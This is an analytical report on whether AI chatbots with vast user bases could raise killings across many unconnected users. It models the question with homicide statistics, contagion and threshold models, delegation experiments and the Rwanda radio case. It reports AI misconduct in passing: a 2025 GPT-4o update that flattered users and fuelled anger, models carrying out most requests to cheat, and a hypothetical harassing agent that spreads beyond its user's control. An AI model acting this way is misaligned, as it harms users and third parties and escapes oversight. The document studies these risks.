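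In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt warns of a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. Few of them would want to, but the more people are able to, the greater the chance that one of them is also willing. It therefore makes sense to restrict access to the ability. It is far too late to do this for ordinary murder, because most adults are already capable of it.

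Brundage and colleagues expect AI to increase the number of people capable of a given attack, the rate at which each can attack, and the range of targets worth attacking. They base this on the efficiency and scalability of AI systems. A system is efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, which lets more people carry out the attack. It is scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times, which lets existing attackers do more. Their example is fraudulent email tailored to its recipient. Writing a convincing one takes skilled research, so fraudsters reserve them for valuable targets, but automation could make almost anyone worth deceiving.

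The analogy with murder is weaker than it looks. Skilled labour limits how many tailored emails a fraudster can send, but lack of skill rarely keeps angry people from killing. A higher rate of attack per person also matters little when each killer has only one or two victims.

Brundage and colleagues also contrast cyberattacks with physical attacks. A few large companies, such as Google, can defend many people at once against cyberattacks. Physical attacks can happen anywhere, and many places cannot afford strong defences. Many-user violence shares features with both. The killings would happen in thousands of scattered places, so guarding every possible victim would be impossible. But the help for all of them would pass through one company's servers, and that company can act on the conversations.

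### Has the power to kill really spread?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that people warn of such a trend in guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but says he has yet to see a data series that shows it for any of them. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of theoretical lethality. The Kalashnikov and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

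Kelly's claim is hard to believe if he meant it literally, since one person with an automatic rifle can surely kill more people than one with a sword. Sandberg's claim is more cautious and harder to dismiss. Neither directly contradicts the possibility of mass violence by many users, which does not require any individual to become able to kill more people, so the relevant data would be the number of killers over time.

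The lack of a trend strengthens the suspicion that advice and practical help would add few murders. If individuals have always been able to kill, something other than inability must have stopped most of them.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". A policy designed around an extreme and unlikely scenario may do badly in ordinary conditions, and for every extreme scenario that would justify more government, there may be another that would justify less. This is a good reason to be wary of universal surveillance as a response to many-user violence. The argument is weaker against modest measures, because governments deal with murder all the time.

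Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis. His "Friendly World Hypothesis" holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if governments remain as limited as they are. Nielsen sees a continuum between the two positions. He says he implicitly believed the friendly one for most of his life, but he does not defend it. He now thinks it could be wrong because of the last century of science, including nuclear weapons, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious.

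Many-user violence could happen even in a friendly world, because civilisation would survive it. Someone who is confident that no black ball exists still has to consider whether an AI application could cause tens of thousands of murders. That question is also easier to investigate than Bostrom's hypothesis, which Nielsen points out is not testable in the usual sense because it covers all the technologies people might ever invent. Chatbots and murders both exist already, so researchers could in principle look for a link, although they would need to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else that changes murder rates.

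Nielsen adds that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. Fire does much less damage where there are fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and suitable laws. The same chatbot might likewise contribute to many deaths in one country and hardly any in another where weapons are harder to get or people have friends who notice when something is wrong.

### The nearest published sketches

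*Killer Apps: Low-Speed, Large-Scale AI Weapons*, by Feldman, Dant and Foulds (2024), describes weapons that would manipulate people and disrupt organisations without physically harming anyone, so it is less close to many-user violence than its title suggests. It is unrelated to the CCDH report of the same name. In one experiment, GPT-4 rewrote a business email with altered names and dates and extra requests for documents, which would have wasted the recipient's time without looking like an attack. The inspiration was an American sabotage manual from the Second World War, which encouraged civilians in enemy territory to obstruct things in small ways that would add up.

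The manual's many small acts resemble many-user violence, as does the prospect of AI that influences thousands of individuals with messages tailored to each. But Feldman, Dant and Foulds expect people to operate these weapons, because an autonomous one might turn on the citizens or leaders of the country using it. Many-user violence differs from the attack they describe because nobody directs it as a campaign.

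The Foundation for American Innovation's blog post *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) comes closer to the subject of this report. It imagines a man who tells an AI agent to terrorise a former partner. The agent threatens and harasses her, and finds her again when she moves. He eventually regrets this, but by then the agent is running on thousands of computers and he cannot stop it. She downloads a harmful agent of her own to take revenge. The post suggests that a small minority of people behaving like this could create an "agentic tragedy of the commons", in which their separate private acts spoil conditions for everyone.

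This case resembles many-user violence in that people act on private grudges, decide separately and each target a single victim. It differs in that nobody dies and people run the software on their own machines, so no provider could cut them off. The agent's copies also coordinate with each other after its user has lost control of them. The case therefore starts as misuse and ends up close to rogue AI, although the agent is still pursuing the goal its user gave it.

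The woman's revenge adds a motive that the basic form of many-user violence lacks, since she had no wish to hurt anyone until somebody used an agent against her. If attacks became common, people might use harmful agents out of fear or retaliation, including people who would never have attacked first. That would bring the scenario closer to Bostrom's type-2b, in which ordinary people have reasons to take part. The decisions would also no longer be fully separate, since each attack would give its victim a reason to launch another.

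## What would have to change for many more people to kill

Most people who wish somebody dead never try to kill them, and many of those who try fail. The number of deaths among an application's users therefore depends on how many want to kill, how many of those act on it, and how often an attempt ends in death:

deaths = users × share who want to kill × share of those who attempt it × deaths per attempt

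Some of these deaths would have happened without the application, so its contribution is the difference between two such products:

extra deaths = N × (w₁a₁d₁ − w₀a₀d₀)

Here N is the number of users, w the share who want to kill, a the share of those people who attempt to, and d the average number of deaths per attempt. Subscript 1 marks values with the application, and subscript 0 marks values for the same people without it. As with uplift, the values without the application include the effect of any help those people would have found elsewhere.

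Nobody can observe the same people both with and without the application, so researchers would have to estimate how much violence there would be without it from similar people who do not use it, or from the years before it existed. The application could also save lives overall, if it talks more people out of violence than into it.

Because the factors multiply, an application that raised w, a and d by 10% each would raise deaths by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). But raising one factor can also lower another. Suppose a chatbot doubles the number of users who want to kill, but the new ones are less committed and a tenth as likely to try. Deaths would then rise by only 10%.

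Some factors can also rise much further than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that one user in 1,000 wants to kill, and that each attempt targets one person and succeeds one time in four. Better planning could at most quadruple the deaths, while the number of users who want to kill could grow up to a thousandfold. A catastrophic total would probably have to come from more people wanting to kill or trying to.

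### Comparison with biological attacks

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a similar calculation for biological attacks. In their model, an attacker who already intends to attack must get through a number of independent steps, and the chance of getting through them all is the product of the chances at each step. Powerful actors are far rarer than weak ones but do better at each step, and the model implies that a powerful actor would probably be behind any attack that happened. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

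For example, suppose an expert has a 90% chance of completing each step of an attack, an amateur has a 50% chance, and there are 100 amateurs for every expert. If the attack takes ten steps, the expert succeeds 35% of the time and each amateur 0.1% of the time, so a successful attack is more than three times as likely to come from the expert as from all the amateurs together. If it takes two steps, a successful attack is about 30 times as likely to come from the amateurs as from the expert.

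An ordinary murder takes very few steps, so people with no special skills can commit it. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* also considers steps of unequal difficulty, and identifies the hardest step as the main limit on who can complete them all. The hardest step is probably technical in an attack with a pathogen, while in a murder it is probably being willing to kill.

A short chain also gives investigators less to notice. Montague (2023), replying to Sandberg and Nelson, argues that intelligence services should look for the large research programme that a highly destructive biological weapon requires. That search would not find someone planning to kill a neighbour, because they don't need a research programme.

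GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a way to estimate risk from tests of AI capabilities, using past cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. In one of its scenarios, the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points. Like an uplift study, a capability test would miss any effect that conversations with an AI have on people's motives.

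### How common the wish is

Thoughts of killing are common. In a 1993 survey by the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets, most of the American students, both men and women, said they had at some time fantasised about killing someone. Hardly any can have meant it seriously, so the share of people who "want to kill" depends heavily on how strictly one defines wanting.

Killings are much easier to count. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* puts the world homicide rate at 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. If one person in 1,000 seriously wanted to kill somebody in a given year, and each killer had one victim, only about 5% of those people would have killed. The one in 1,000 is a guess, but any plausible figure would mean that far more people seriously want to kill than actually do.

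People kill for different reasons, and a chatbot could not affect all of them equally. Partners or relatives commit almost 60% of killings of women and 11% of killings of men, according to the UN Statistics Division. Since men make up 80% of victims, about a fifth of all homicides happen within families or couples. A chatbot that agrees with every complaint could plausibly feed a grudge against a husband or a brother. *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*, a press release from the UN's crime office, attributes about another fifth of homicides to gangs and organised crime. A chatbot probably has less influence there, because gang members kill over territory and money and already encourage each other.

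Providers are in a better position than anyone to estimate how many of their users want to kill. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis in their conversations. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* gives the shares for a given week:

- 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
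- 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.
- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the numbers are rough. None of the categories covers an intention to harm someone else, and no provider appears to publish a figure for that. The existing figures cannot be used as a substitute, because most people in a mental-health crisis are not violent towards others.

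A provider can change how its application responds to such users fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental-health experts cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. OpenAI measured this itself, and it assessed the chatbot's replies, not what users did afterwards. Still, the result suggests that a careless update could make the replies worse by a similar amount.

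### Why most people who want to kill do not

The sociologist Randall Collins argues in *Violence* (2008) that face-to-face confrontation makes people tense and afraid, however angry they are. He worked from photographs, videos and eyewitness accounts, and concluded that most confrontations end in bluster and that people who do fight are usually bad at it. Violence happens when something helps people overcome the tension, such as a weak victim, a cheering crowd, or distance.

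If Collins is right, the share of people who attempt a killing could stay low even if more people wanted to kill. A chatbot might partly replace the cheering crowd, but the conversation usually happens before the confrontation, and the attacker still has to face the victim. His theory applies less well to planned murders, in which the killer may avoid a confrontation altogether.

Several writers on AI also suggest that distance makes it easier to harm people. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), observes that people find it easier to insult someone over the Internet than to their face. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an assassin who uses an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun, and so doesn't have to be present or look at the victim. However, advice from a chatbot puts no distance between killer and victim.

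Fear of arrest stops some people too. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on deterrence, concludes that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. That likelihood varies widely between countries. American police have solved between about half and two-thirds of murders since the 1990s, while German police solve more than nine in ten.

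People are deterred by the risk of arrest they believe they face, so an application could affect their fear without changing the real risk. A chatbot that assured users they would get away with killing might embolden some of them even if it was wrong, and it might well be wrong, since the conversation itself can become evidence. But many killers act in a rage or expect to die or go to prison, and the chance of arrest makes little difference to them.

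### What people ask machines to do

The best experiments on whether AI weakens moral restraint are about cheating. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 of them. In the first, nearly 600 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for every point reported, up to 60 cents, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

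Among people who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to let a computer program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

| How the person gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls without a program | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
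| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that vague instructions would lead to more cheating, because somebody who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the program to lie. They had not expected honesty to fall when people had to spell out the rules.

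A later experiment is more relevant because its 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people do with chatbots. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, whereas only 5% of people cheated when they reported for themselves. But there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other humans. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told humans to declare (83% versus 85% on average).

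Across the two tasks, humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The four AI models, all old by the standards of 2026, carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. They refused most often when an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating was added to the end of the user's message.

This is weak evidence about killing. Misreporting a die roll for a few cents has no visible victim, and most people would not think much worse of themselves for it. The biggest effect also came from an instruction vague enough to let people avoid admitting what they were asking for. A request to kill somebody is hard to phrase that vaguely, although a user could ask an agent to make a problem go away and not check how. Providers also train their models much harder to refuse violence than to refuse to misreport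 a die roll.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared loss. One possible reason is that people who instruct an agent decide in advance and cannot react in anger to what the others do. If so, having to delegate a violent act might prevent some killings, because many happen in the heat of the moment. The same paper also cites Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine instead of a person. The effect of delegation therefore seems to depend on the task, and nobody has tested it for violence.

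### How deadly an attempt is

Whether an attack kills depends partly on the weapon. In a 1968 study of Chicago police records, the criminologist Franklin Zimring found that attacks with guns killed about five times as often as attacks with knives. He argued that most attackers in both groups had no settled intention to kill, and that the weapon they happened to have often determined whether an assault became a murder.

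Weapons probably affect whether an attack kills, even if people who are determined to kill tend to choose guns. Anthony Braga and Philip Cook (2018) tested a related question by comparing fatal and non-fatal shootings in Boston. They found that victims' survival depended on the type of gun, although the number and position of the wounds did not differ between types. The attackers' determination alone is unlikely to explain this.

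A chatbot cannot supply weapons, so its effect on deaths per attempt depends on the weapons its users already have. Attackers used firearms in about 75% of killings in the Americas in 2021, compared with 17% in Europe and 18% in Asia, according to UNODC. If a chatbot led equal numbers of people in each region to attempt murder, more of the victims would probably die in the Americas. The chatbot's advice might make some attempts more likely to succeed, but an attempt on one person can cause at most one death.

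### What only an agent or a device could change

Somebody who wants another person dead but cannot face doing it has to find a human who will, and that human may refuse or go to the police. Carlini makes this argument about large attacks that need several people with different skills. He argues that most people are not evil, so every extra accomplice adds a chance of exposure, while a model has no moral reservations. An ordinary murder rarely needs an accomplice, so the argument applies mainly to people who want somebody else to do the killing.

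The cheating experiments suggest how much it could matter for them, since most humans refused the worst requests and most of the models did not. A machine that killed on command would remove the confrontation Collins describes and the need for a willing accomplice. It could also reduce the fear of arrest. Brundage and colleagues imagine a robot assassination in which police trace the robot to the shop that sold it but learn that the buyer paid cash.

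Such a machine could raise the share of people who attempt a killing far more than advice could. In the earlier guess, one person in 1,000 seriously wants to kill, and 5% of those people kill each year. If a machine raised that 5% to 50%, there would be ten times as many killings, even if no more people wanted to kill. But this would take cheap and capable robots, better software, and a provider willing to let its application operate the robots.

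Until such devices exist, an application could cause many more killings mainly by changing what people want or feel entitled to do, which it could do through conversation alone.

### A worked example

Suppose an application has 1.2 billion weekly users, half as many again as ChatGPT had in October 2025. Suppose also that these users kill people at the world average rate, and that the application has no effect on them. At 5.1 victims per 100,000, they would still kill about 61,000 people a year:

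1,200,000,000 × 5.1 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 61,000

At UNODC's 2021 rate of 5.8 homicides per 100,000 people, the total would be about 70,000. The total depends much more on where the users live than on which global rate is used. The UN Statistics Division puts the rate at 0.9 in eastern and south-eastern Asia and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean. If all the users killed at the Asian rate, the total would be about 11,000, and at the Latin American and Caribbean rate it would be about 232,000. Their age and sex would matter too, because young men commit a large share of murders.

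If the application raised the number of killings by 1%, about 610 more people would die each year, or one for every two million users. This could happen even if almost nobody reacted badly to it.

Those deaths would be very hard to find in the statistics. If the killings were independent of each other, chance alone would typically make the yearly total vary by about 250, the square root of 61,000. An extra 610 would stand out only if researchers knew exactly how many killings to expect, and they do not. Those 610 deaths would also be only about 0.15% of all homicides worldwide, while the world homicide rate fell by about ten times as much, an average of 1.6% a year, between 2015 and 2024.

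Police files would not show whether the application caused more killings either. Even if detectives recorded every killer who used it, about 99 in 100 of those killings would have happened anyway. Comparing users with non-users is also difficult, because people who are already lonely or angry may spend more time talking to a chatbot. Researchers could learn more if a provider released an update in some countries months before others, and murders rose in the same order.

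The extra deaths would be easier to see if they were concentrated in one place. England and Wales usually have between 500 and 700 homicides a year, so another 610 there would roughly double the total. People would notice the increase but might still disagree about its cause. Murders in the United States rose by nearly 30%, or about 4,900 deaths, in 2020, and criminologists still argue about how much the pandemic, gun sales and changes in policing each contributed.

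### How large a rise would be a catastrophe

There is no agreed number of murders at which a rise becomes a catastrophe. The table shows what different rises would mean for the same 1.2 billion users. The last column is based on about 420,000 homicides a year worldwide, the 2024 rate applied to 8.2 billion people.

| Rise in killings by users | Extra deaths a year | Share of homicides worldwide |
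|---|---|---|
| 1% | 610 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 6,100 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 31,000 | 7% |
| 100% | 61,000 | 15% |

A 1% rise would be a terrible record for a consumer product, but it is not what people usually mean by an AI catastrophe. A 16% rise would cause about 10,000 extra deaths a year. A 78% rise would cause about as many extra deaths as the 48,011 civilian deaths in armed conflict that the UN Statistics Division reports for 2024, the highest figure since at least 2015. It seems reasonable to call anything in that range a catastrophe, although the lower end is debatable. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and few people call that a catastrophe, probably because the deaths are accidental and the number is familiar.

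How quickly the deaths occur also matters. A 1% rise that lasted 20 years would kill about 12,000 people, but governments and providers would have 20 years to discover it. The same number of deaths in a single month would be an emergency from the first week.

OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment gives a rough idea of how strong the effect would have to be. If 0.15% of 1.2 billion users were unusually attached to the application, that would be 1.8 million people. If all the extra killings came from this group, a 1% rise would require about one in 3,000 of them to kill somebody in a year because of the application, and a doubling would require one in 30. A 1% rise is hard to rule out with any existing evidence, but a doubling would be an extraordinary effect for conversation to have, unless the killings also began to prompt more killings.

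## How separate killings could come at the same time

Murders by unconnected people should occur at a nearly steady rate. At the world average rate, the 1.2 billion users imagined above would commit about 167 murders a day, and chance would typically move that count up or down by about 13, the square root of 167. A day with 250 murders would practically never happen unless something linked them.

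One killing could lead to others by emboldening people, giving them an example to copy, or keeping the police so busy that the next killer is more likely to get away with it. A single event, such as a change to the application, could also affect all the killers at once.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explains how people's reactions to each other can turn a tiny difference into a huge one. He defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. At that point, the benefits of rioting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. Thresholds range from 0% for an instigator, who will riot even if nobody else does, to 100% for someone who would never join.

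Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of zero, the next a threshold of one, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of zero breaks a window. The person with a threshold of one then joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with a threshold of two, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

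If the person with a threshold of one had a threshold of two instead, the instigator would still break the window, but nobody else would join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one person. The average threshold would barely change, from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey of the crowd's average willingness to riot could not have predicted the difference. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

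If F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower, and rₜ is the share rioting at one moment, the share rioting at the next moment is:

rₜ₊₁ = F(rₜ)

The riot stops growing when r = F(r). Granovetter also considers a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds are spread, is just below 12.2, but almost everybody does if it is slightly higher. A chatbot that calmed most of its users but inflamed a few could have a similar effect by spreading the thresholds without changing their average.

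The model fits riots much better than murder. People in a crowd can see how many others have joined, but chatbot users cannot see each other and would have to rely on the news. Homicide is already so common that a few thousand more killings would hardly change the news people hear. Most people also presumably have a threshold of 100% for murder. Thresholds might matter if people began to recognise and count killings with a chatbot's help as a distinct type of crime, or if a chatbot falsely assured a user that many people in the same position had already killed.

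### Imitation

Most of the statistical research on whether killings prompt other killings is about mass killings in the United States. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, studied 232 attacks between 2006 and 2013 in which at least four people died. Their model, slightly simplified, is:

expected attacks on a day = baseline + n × (sum of the influence of earlier attacks on that day)

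The average number of further attacks that each attack directly prompts is n. Each attack's influence fades exponentially. For the 176 attacks with firearms, n was estimated at 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), and the influence lasted 13 days on average. For school shootings, the estimate was 0.22. Attacks that were close in time did not tend to be close in place, which makes sense if people got the idea from national news.

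Attacks prompted by imitation can prompt others in turn. One original attack leads to n attacks directly, n² at the next step, and so on. As long as n is below 1, the average size of the whole cluster, including the original attack, is:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − n)

If n is 0.30, the average cluster contains 1.43 attacks, so imitation adds 43% to the attacks that would have happened anyway. The average size rises steeply as n approaches 1. At 1, each attack leads to one more on average, and the average size has no limit.

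In *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, Boyd and Molyneux (2021) let the influence of each shooting on later ones fade in whatever pattern best fitted the data. Their estimates depend heavily on which list of attacks they used. The cluster sizes in the table follow from the formula above.

| Data | Attacks included | n | Average cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
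| Mother Jones | Three or more killed | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Gun Violence Archive | Four or more shot | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| Stanford | Three or more shot | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| Brady Campaign | Three or more shot | 0.90 | 10.1 |

The highest figure is hard to believe. Boyd and Molyneux assumed that the underlying rate of attacks was constant, so a gradual rise could look like contagion in their model. Towers and colleagues let that rate change with longer-term trends. In the Brady data, 77% of the supposed imitations came more than two weeks after the attack they were linked to, as one would expect if the model were picking up a slow trend.

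Other researchers doubt there is any short-term contagion. In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek compared the same 232 killings with 500 sets of random dates and found no evidence of it. In *Random Acts of Violence*, King and Jacobson (2017) found that 323 mass killings up to October 2016 appeared evenly spread over time.

*Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez, 2018) replied that Lankford and Tomek's test was not sensitive enough. The test relied mainly on how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. Chance alone predicts 69% and the contagion model predicts 71%, so that count could not distinguish between them. Contagion should produce more killings than chance predicts in the first few days and fewer after about a week. The data show the early surplus, and it appeared again in 102 later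 killings that neither team had used. This answers Lankford and Tomek well, but it does not establish what caused the surplus.

The criminologist James Alan Fox thinks outside forces could explain such patterns. The Trace (2023), a news organisation that covers gun violence, quotes him as saying, "School shootings certainly only happen when school is in session." In a 2021 study, he and four co-authors found that public mass shootings led to a burst of news coverage, but did not find that the coverage led to more shootings.

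The Trace also describes a 2022 study by the economists Michael Jetter and Jay Walker that reached the opposite conclusion. Natural disasters crowd other stories out of the news, and when a disaster reduced ABC's evening news coverage of shootings, fewer shootings followed. This is better evidence that coverage leads to shootings than timing alone, because shootings do not cause natural disasters. However, a disaster might also affect violence in other ways.

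Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, call the evidence on short-term contagion mixed. They also describe research on copycats who modeled themselves on a specific earlier attacker. Nearly 80% of these copycats attacked more than a year later, and the average gap was about eight years. Imitation that slow adds to the total number of deaths but doesn't make them happen at the same time.

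Most killings in many-user violence would have only one or two victims. Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among about 370 shootings with three or fewer deaths. Their estimate of n for these shootings was 0.28, close to the estimate for mass killings but too uncertain to rule out zero. They suggest that smaller shootings may be too common to cause a sensation. Ordinary murders are even more common, so n is probably lower for them.

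If n were 0.30 for the application's users, the 610 extra deaths in the earlier example of a 1% rise would become about 870, a real increase but far short of a catastrophe. Killings that involved a chatbot might attract more coverage than other murders, at least while such cases were new, and the reports would spread both the idea of killing and the idea of consulting a chatbot.

### Overloaded police

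Police can investigate only so many crimes at once. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show how this limit can allow one rise in crime to lead to another. When offences increase but the capacity to punish them does not, each offender's risk of punishment falls, which encourages more people to offend.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would each commit a crime if the chance of punishment were below 50%, and that the police can solve 100 cases a year. If 50 people offend, the police can solve every case, and almost everyone else holds back. If 400 people offend, the chance of punishment is 25%, so all 1,000 decide the crime is worth the risk, and the chance drops to 10%. The tipping point is 200 offences, where the chance of punishment is 50%. With the same people and the same police, crime spreads above that number and dies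 down below it.

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman compares this to a school class. The same children with the same teacher may behave well or badly depending on accidents at the start of the lesson. He adds that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect. In the invented example, enough extra staff to solve 600 cases would raise the chance of punishment to 60% even with 1,000 offences. People would stop offending, so the extra staff could leave and the original police could keep crime low while punishing hardly anyone.

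*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) shows that the same thing can happen whenever an authority must set its resources in advance and cannot expand them quickly. Murder investigations partly fit this description. Police forces can move detectives from burglary to murder within days, but they cannot train new ones that fast.

The effect would be weaker for murder, because many killers ignore the risk of punishment. The rest respond to the risk they perceive, as Tyler argues in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), and few people know what share of murders their local police solve. If that share fell, some would eventually hear about it, but probably too late to join a sudden wave.

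American police solved a smaller share of murders in 2020, when killings jumped, than in 2019. This fits the idea that a surge in killings overloads the police, but the pandemic also disrupted police work. Even if the extra murders lowered the risk of being caught, that lower risk may not have caused any more murders.

The killings would also have to be concentrated in one place, as in the earlier example of 610 extra murders in England and Wales. Even there, overload could prolong an already large wave of killings but could hardly start one.

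### One change for every user

An update to a chatbot can start a wave of killings even if there have been no earlier ones. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Besides flattering users, the new version tended towards "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which OpenAI had not intended.

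ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback, which suggests it had relied too much on what pleased them in the moment.

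No published evidence appears to link those few days to a rise in violence, and crime statistics could not have shown whether there was one. At the world average rate, 500 million people would commit about 280 killings in four days, give or take 17 by chance. If the update had raised that number by 10%, the 28 extra deaths would have been too few to stand out, and they would have been spread across many countries.

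The delay between a conversation and a killing would make the effect even harder to see. An update reaches users at nearly the same time, but one person might act within a day and another after months of brooding, so the killings would start together and then spread out. A short exposure might not change anyone's mind about murder, since people with a long-standing grudge have usually had plenty of time to consider killing.

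The GPT-4o update was so crudely flattering that users complained in public. A subtler change might go unnoticed for months, which would give it much longer to affect people. A provider can reverse an update for everyone almost as quickly as it released it, but only after someone has recognised the problem.

Fox's objection about mass shootings applies here too, because a cluster caused by an update could look like imitation. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by who kills and where. After a bad update, killings should rise among the chatbot's users but not among other people, including in countries that pay little attention to each other's news. Imitation should follow news coverage and affect people who have never used the chatbot.

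A common cause can also strengthen the other mechanisms. In Granovetter's crowd with one rioter, suppose something lowers every threshold above zero by one. Two people are now willing to join a single rioter, and the riot grows to all 100 because almost everyone's attitude changed slightly at the same time. If killings also prompted imitators at the rate Towers and colleagues estimated for mass killings, each death caused by the update would lead to about 1.43 deaths in total, including the first.

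### Rwanda: one radio station and many killers

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda is the closest historical test of whether one medium can lead large numbers of people to kill. In about 100 days, the killers murdered at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. That is roughly two or three deaths per perpetrator, though soldiers and militiamen did far more than their share of the killing.

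The Rwandan radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi before and during the genocide. To test whether the broadcasts made a difference, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared the number of people prosecuted for genocide violence in villages with better and worse reception. Reception varied because hills blocked the signal in some villages, and the position of the hills should have had nothing to do with how willing the villagers were to kill. Comparing listeners with other people would not have shown the broadcasts' effect, because those who already hated the Tutsi may have been keener to listen.

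Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station. Because he relied on prosecutions, his figures imply a total of about 510,000, more than twice Straus's estimate. If the broadcasts accounted for 10% of Straus's total instead, they would have added 17,500 to 21,000 perpetrators.

The broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. People who had heard the station apparently drew in others through personal contact. In many-user violence, the users would be strangers with no such contact, so this indirect effect would be missing.

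Critics doubt that the station mattered even that much. One critic argues that good reception in a village is a poor guide to whether people there listened, and found that including reception did not help Yanagizawa-Drott's model predict violence in data it had not been fitted to. Straus argues that most perpetrators joined because other men and local officials recruited or pressured them face to face. The 10% figure is best read as a disputed estimate.

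A more serious limit on the comparison is that a state organised the genocide, whereas the state would try to stop or punish a chatbot user who commits murder. The Journalist's Resource describes RTLM as a key outlet for the Hutu-led government. The army, the militias and many local officials took part in the killing, and people who refused to join could be in danger.

The broadcasts were also public. In a 2009 draft of the paper, Yanagizawa modelled them as a public signal about the value of violence. Listeners knew that their neighbours had heard the same message, so they had reason to expect that others would take part. A user who gets similar encouragement from a chatbot does not learn that thousands of others are getting it too.

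Rwanda had about 7 million people, so 51,000 perpetrators would be about one in 140. Doubling the killings among the 1.2 billion imagined users would take only about one in 20,000 of them. The radio estimate, if it is right, shows that a single medium can move a far larger share of people than that to violence when a government is urging them on and nobody expects punishment. It is weak evidence of what a medium could do in a country at peace, where both conditions are absent.

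### Killings ordered through messaging apps

Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the term "violence as a service" for attacks that criminals order online and pay strangers to carry out. Recruiters find these strangers, many of them teenagers, through social media and messaging apps. At first glance, the result can look like many-user violence, because young people in different countries who have never met each attack somebody after using the same app.

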